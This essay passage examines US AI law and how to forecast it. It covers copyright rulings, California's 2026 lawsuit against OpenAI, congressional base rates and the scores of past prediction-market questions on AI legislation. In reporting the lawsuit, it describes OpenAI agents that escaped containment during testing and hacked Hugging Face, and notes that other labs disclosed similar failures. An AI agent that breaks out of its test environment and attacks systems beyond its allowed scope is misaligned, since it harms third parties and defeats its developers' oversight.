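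Congress never decided whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work, so *ROSS* could count as a case where old law covers a new use and produces a result Congress didn't choose. It is too early to measure how long Congress takes to respond, because the Supreme Court could still take the case. The case also doesn't settle the question for chatbots, since ROSS's tool found judgments without writing anything. In June 2025, two federal trial judges in California found that AI companies had made fair use of books. Japan and the EU settled the question before any such dispute reached their courts. Japan allowed copying for data analysis in 2018, and the EU did so in 2019 but let copyright owners opt out of commercial uses.

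### Agents that hack: California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but he did not rely on SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and an 1872 public nuisance provision, which the state has used against many kinds of widespread harm.

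Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The fraud claim is based on the company's assurances that it tested models in secure conditions under constant watch. The nuisance claim is that testing dangerous models in a flawed environment endangers everyone with a computer on the internet. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

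Four non-profit groups had already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that law have had to show that they lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to Bonta. A court could therefore dismiss the groups' suit without deciding whether the law covers runaway agents.

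The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers the method used to break into Hugging Face, but there may be no one to prosecute under it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state that broke in this way would probably have violated the act. But the act punishes people who access a computer intentionally, and OpenAI's staff had told the models to hack a test system, not another company. A prosecutor would have to find a person who meant to break into Hugging Face. The Lords faced a different problem in 1988, when two men had plainly meant to break in but the statute did not cover their method.

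Any decision is probably months away, and the first would come from a trial judge whose ruling binds no other court. If the judge rejects Bonta's theories and the appeals courts agree, legislators can start from the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If Bonta wins, California will have a remedy under a statute from 1872, and OpenAI and its competitors will have more reason than the state to ask for a new law.

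## How can this record be used to forecast AI law?

California's suit against OpenAI could end with a judge deciding that no existing law covers what the company's agents did. To estimate the probability that legislators would then pass a statute, a forecaster can start with the share of similar past rulings (the reference class) that led to one, then raise or lower that figure for whatever makes the new case unusual.

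California's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, shows why the second step matters. In September 2024 bettors gave Governor Newsom about an even chance of vetoing it, although he vetoed only around 15 per cent of bills. In the forum discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant wanted evidence that this bill was different. Another replied that Newsom, a visible target with presidential ambitions, would care more than state legislators did about opposition from national Democrats. By 20 September, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 75 per cent. Newsom vetoed the bill nine days later. He signed 17 other AI bills that season, according to the law firm Linklaters. The usual veto rate was a good guide to most AI bills, but not to SB 1047, which faced the strongest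 opposition.

### A ruling in early 2027

Suppose a federal appeals court finds in March 2027 that no statute makes a developer liable for damage done by its autonomous AI agent, and nobody appeals. The question to forecast is whether Congress will enact a statute aimed at that gap within one, two or three years. A law shielding developers would count, as would one letting victims sue, because Alabama closed its gap on frozen embryos by taking away a legal claim.

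Legislatures closed seven of the 22 gaps in the pooled record within a year, eight within two years and 11 within three. But the fastest closures came from Massachusetts, Alabama and Britain. Congress was slower and has slowed further, closing all three of its gaps from before 1999 but only three of the 11 since.

| Past cases counted | Statute within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
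| All 22 gaps | 32% | 36% | 50% |
| Congress, 14 gaps | 21% | 29% | 43% |
| Congress since 1999, 11 gaps | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| The same, plus eight forgotten open cases | 5% | 11% | 16% |
| Supreme Court decisions that invited Congress to act | – | – | Under 14% |

The fourth row is based on a guess that the record omits as many open congressional cases as it includes, since rulings that nobody acted on are easy to forget. The last row uses the earlier rough estimate that Congress eventually overrides 27 per cent of decisions that invite it to. Half of all overrides take longer than 4.64 years, so fewer than half of those overrides would come within three years.

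All of these rates are uncertain because they are based on few cases. For example, legislatures passed a statute within a year in 3 of 14 cases, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5 to 51 per cent.

How often Congress responds to a ruling also depends on the type of ruling. Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?* describes a study that found 12 congressional responses to 41 decisions in which the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Rehnquist struck down acts of Congress, a rate of 29 per cent. It puts the usual rate for decisions interpreting statutes below 10 per cent. The ruling imagined here would interpret statutes without striking any down, so the lower rate is the better guide.

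Forecasters could get a better base rate for how often Congress fixes legal gaps from a list that judges have already made. *Interbranch Information Sharing* describes a project in which federal appeals judges send Congress opinions that reveal problems in statutes. Between 2007 and 2019, nine of the 13 appeals courts sent 61 opinions raising 59 separate problems. Judges chose them before anyone knew what Congress would do, so a count of how many Congress later fixed would not favour famous successes. Some problems may remain unfixed because legislators think the court got the answer right, as the federal judiciary acknowledges in its own account from U.S. Courts.

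Until someone makes that count, the fourth row is the most sensible starting point. Rounded, it gives a 5 per cent chance of a statute within a year, 10 per cent within two and 15 per cent within three.

### Adjusting the estimate

The adjustments are easier to make using odds. A 15 per cent chance is odds of 15 to 85, and doubling the odds to 30 to 85 gives a 26 per cent chance. An increase of about that size is reasonable for the imagined ruling because legislators already have a draft that would make developers liable, the SAFE AI Act, which they can reintroduce after it lapses in January. The Hugging Face hack has also alarmed the public.

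Gaps with a ready answer closed within a year far more often than others, but most of them had no strong opposition, so the pooled record is weak grounds for a larger increase. Bills are also easy to write, but of the nearly 70,000 that members of Congress introduced between 2001 and 2015, only 2,513 became law, according to *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016). Rushdi and Akengin studied AI bills in Congress from 2018 to 2025 and found that the bills stall in subcommittees, where leaders can kill a bill without a vote.

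The estimate needs no further cut for ordinary industry opposition, because eight of the 11 recent congressional cases already faced organised resistance.

| Situation after the ruling | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft and public alarm, with industry opposed | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| The same, with a legislative vehicle on a related subject | 17% | 31% | 41% |
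| The same, without a vehicle, but industry drops its opposition | 24% | 40% | 51% |
| The same, without a vehicle, but state law already covers the damage | 5% | 10% | 15% |

The first row is the central forecast, and the other rows give a rough range. A legislative vehicle doubles the odds, the end of organised opposition triples them, and a state law that compensates victims halves them. These multipliers are judgements informed by the record, not measurements. Tripling is cautious, because Congress closed two of the three recent gaps where there was no strong opposition, but only one of the eight where there was. FOSTA, the 2018 law on sex trafficking websites, passed after the big technology companies stopped fighting it.

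State law is the hardest factor to account for in a forecast. A court that finds no statute making an AI developer liable may still let the victim sue for negligence, which in the United States is mostly judge-made state law. If such suits succeed, victims have little reason to go to Congress. But if states impose conflicting duties, developers may ask for a national rule. That would revive the dispute over overriding state laws, which a commentary in Fortune (2026) warned could defeat bipartisan AI bills.

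The forecast should fall if a trial judge issues the ruling and an appeal is pending, since Congress would have a good reason to wait. It should rise if the federal government loses, for example because it can't recover the cost of an agent's attack on its computers. Congress will probably pass three annual defence bills between the ruling and March 2030, which would give it several opportunities to act, but unfinished bills will lapse in January 2029.

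If Congress has not passed a statute by March 2030, the chance that it will pass one soon afterwards will be small. In this record, Congress has not closed any of its eight gaps that stayed open for more than three years. The chance would not be zero, because general overrides sometimes come later.

### Does advanced AI belong in this reference class?

One argument that legislatures will respond faster to AI is that there have been so many warnings. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks in 2026. Few of the 22 gaps were exposed by that many separate incidents. Concern about AI is also bipartisan. In autumn 2025, months before the Hugging Face hack, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation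 Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before release.

A larger incident could change the forecast more than any of the adjustments above. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed experts in May and June 2026, the median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave such an event, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16 per cent chance by 2031. Forecasters most often expected a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, either of which could involve an autonomous agent.

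Legislatures may respond more slowly to AI than they did to earlier technologies. A law drafted in 2027 may describe agents that are out of date by the time it takes effect, which gives opponents a reasonable argument for delay. Rivalry with China gives them another, because any duty on American developers can look like a concession to Chinese ones. That objection hardly arose over drones or photographs taken up women's skirts. AI developers also have more money and more at stake than most of the groups that lost in the older cases.

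The belief that AI cannot be stopped may also make legislators less willing to act. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found an assumption that AI was inevitable, and that laws to limit its spread were therefore neither possible nor desirable. In its reading, Blumenthal shared this view. But he later co-sponsored the testing bill, so the belief may discourage laws that slow AI down more than laws that require developers to test their models.

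Congressional leaders' promises are poor evidence of whether Congress will legislate. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said Congress was drafting "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation to tackle AI", according to Fortune (2023). Three years later it has passed no such law. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* was more accurate, predicting that an attempt to put a ban on state AI laws into the defence bill would probably fail, partly because polarisation made any legislation harder to pass.

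The reference class suits AI reasonably well for what happens inside Congress, because an AI bill needs the same committees, floor time and 60 Senate votes as any other bill. AI differs more in how often it will give Congress reasons to legislate. If three separate rulings each gave Congress a 26 per cent chance of acting within three years, and the chances were independent, at least one statute would follow 59 per cent of the time. The chances are not independent, because the same companies would oppose each bill, so the true figure is lower, though still higher than the 26 per cent for a single ruling.

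### Passing a law and fixing the problem

Forecasts of AI law need separate estimates of whether a law will pass and whether it will work. Congress closed gaps in the record with six statutes, and four of them did much of what their sponsors wanted: the wiretap law, Section 230, the CLOUD Act and the drone registration clause. Prosecutors made little use of FOSTA's new offence, and the NET Act did not stop ordinary people from copying music. At that rate, if the chance that a law passes within three years is 26 per cent, the chance that one passes and works is 17 per cent.

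AI laws may do worse than the earlier laws in this record. California's safety law did not cover the first major incident after it came into force, and the EU postponed the AI Act's central duties before they took effect. If only half of new AI laws work, the combined figure falls to 13 per cent.

Dickinson's objection to technology-specific statutes is another reason to expect trouble from them, because premature rules can lock in early designs and stifle experiments. On that view, a low probability of legislation is not a bad thing. The argument is strongest if negligence law already compensates people harmed by AI agents, and weaker where a court has found that nobody has to pay.

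Forecasters should define "works" before the law exists. For the liability example, a fair test would be whether, within five years of the law taking effect, at least one victim has recovered money under it and no court has struck it down. A law that passed in March 2030 with the SAFE draft's 18-month delay would not take effect until September 2031, so nobody could apply the test until 2036.

### How have forecasts of AI law done?

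Forecasting sites have scored a handful of questions on AI legislation. The final forecasts are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the answer is usually obvious by then. Metaculus users gave a 99 per cent chance that the EU's AI Act would regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, which it did (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*). On the betting market Polymarket, a bet that the United States would enact an AI safety bill in 2025 ended at a tenth of a cent on the dollar, according to the trading record at Struct, and no such bill was enacted that year.

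Earlier forecasts are more informative. On 1 May 2025, forecasters on a site run by the think tank RAND put the chance of a federal law regulating AI that year at about 4 per cent, judging by RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025). In June, Manifold's market *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 47 per cent. Late in the year, the crowd's estimate in Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) rose from 31 to 59 per cent in a day.

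| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 26%, 20 September 2024 | Newsom vetoed it |
| Congress regulates AI in 2025 | 4%, 1 May 2025 | No qualifying law |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 47%, June 2025 | Newsom signed SB 53 |
| New York's RAISE Act becomes law by 7 February 2026 | 59%, late 2025 | Hochul signed it in December |

The Brier score of such a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores zero and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. These four forecasts average 0.13. Forecasters gave higher probabilities to the two laws that passed than to the two that did not, but their probabilities for the state laws were too low. Four questions are far too few to show that the forecasters are skilled.

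The wording of a forecasting question can decide the outcome. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on sexual deepfakes, less than three weeks after the 4 per cent forecast. Under the full rules in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, the Act would not count, because it dealt with publishing AI-generated content and did not directly regulate AI systems or their development. If a slightly broader question had counted the Act, the crowd's forecast would have been badly wrong.

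Prediction markets disagree about the chance of an AI law by the end of 2026, partly because Kalshi, a regulated American betting exchange, would also count some export restrictions. Kalshi's price implied a 32 per cent chance in March, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*. By 3 June it had fallen to 17 per cent, while the price on Polymarket's similar question was 9 per cent, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* and *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. Traders had bet only about $7,100 in total on Kalshi's question, so a single small bet could have moved the price.

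The closest match to the worked example is an option in Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*. In October 2025 it showed a 23 per cent chance that Congress would pass a law by 3 January 2027 increasing liability for harm caused by AI. Congress had passed no such law by 5 December 2026. Only 21 people had traded, so the forecast deserves little weight, but it was well above the 10 per cent that the record suggests for the first year, even after a court has exposed the gap.

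Forecasts of government action should not be treated as forecasts of legislation, because they can include executive action. In Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, 820 forecasters gave a 21 per cent chance of either happening in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts saw a 25 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 per cent chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The directive did not meet the survey's definition because Anthropic had already released the models, but it showed that an administration can restrict a model without waiting for Congress.

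### Why forecasts of AI itself missed in the other direction

Forecasters correctly expected little from Congress in 2025, but they underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. AI researchers did better but also underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected a score of 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

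Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests, though 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking ability. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by late 2026.

This contrast makes sense if laws and economies change only as fast as institutions do, while AI improves with computing power and research. If so, a forecaster who was too cautious about AI should not double every estimate for Congress, because better AI models don't change the number of votes needed to pass a bill.

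But faster progress can bring forward the incidents and rulings that make Congress act. The panel that produced the institute's harm estimates also made the capability forecasts that Todd found too low, and the largest error in Epoch AI's comparison was on hacking. The estimated 16 per cent chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2031 may therefore be too low. If such an event came soon after the ruling, the forecast for a liability statute would need to move towards the top of its range.
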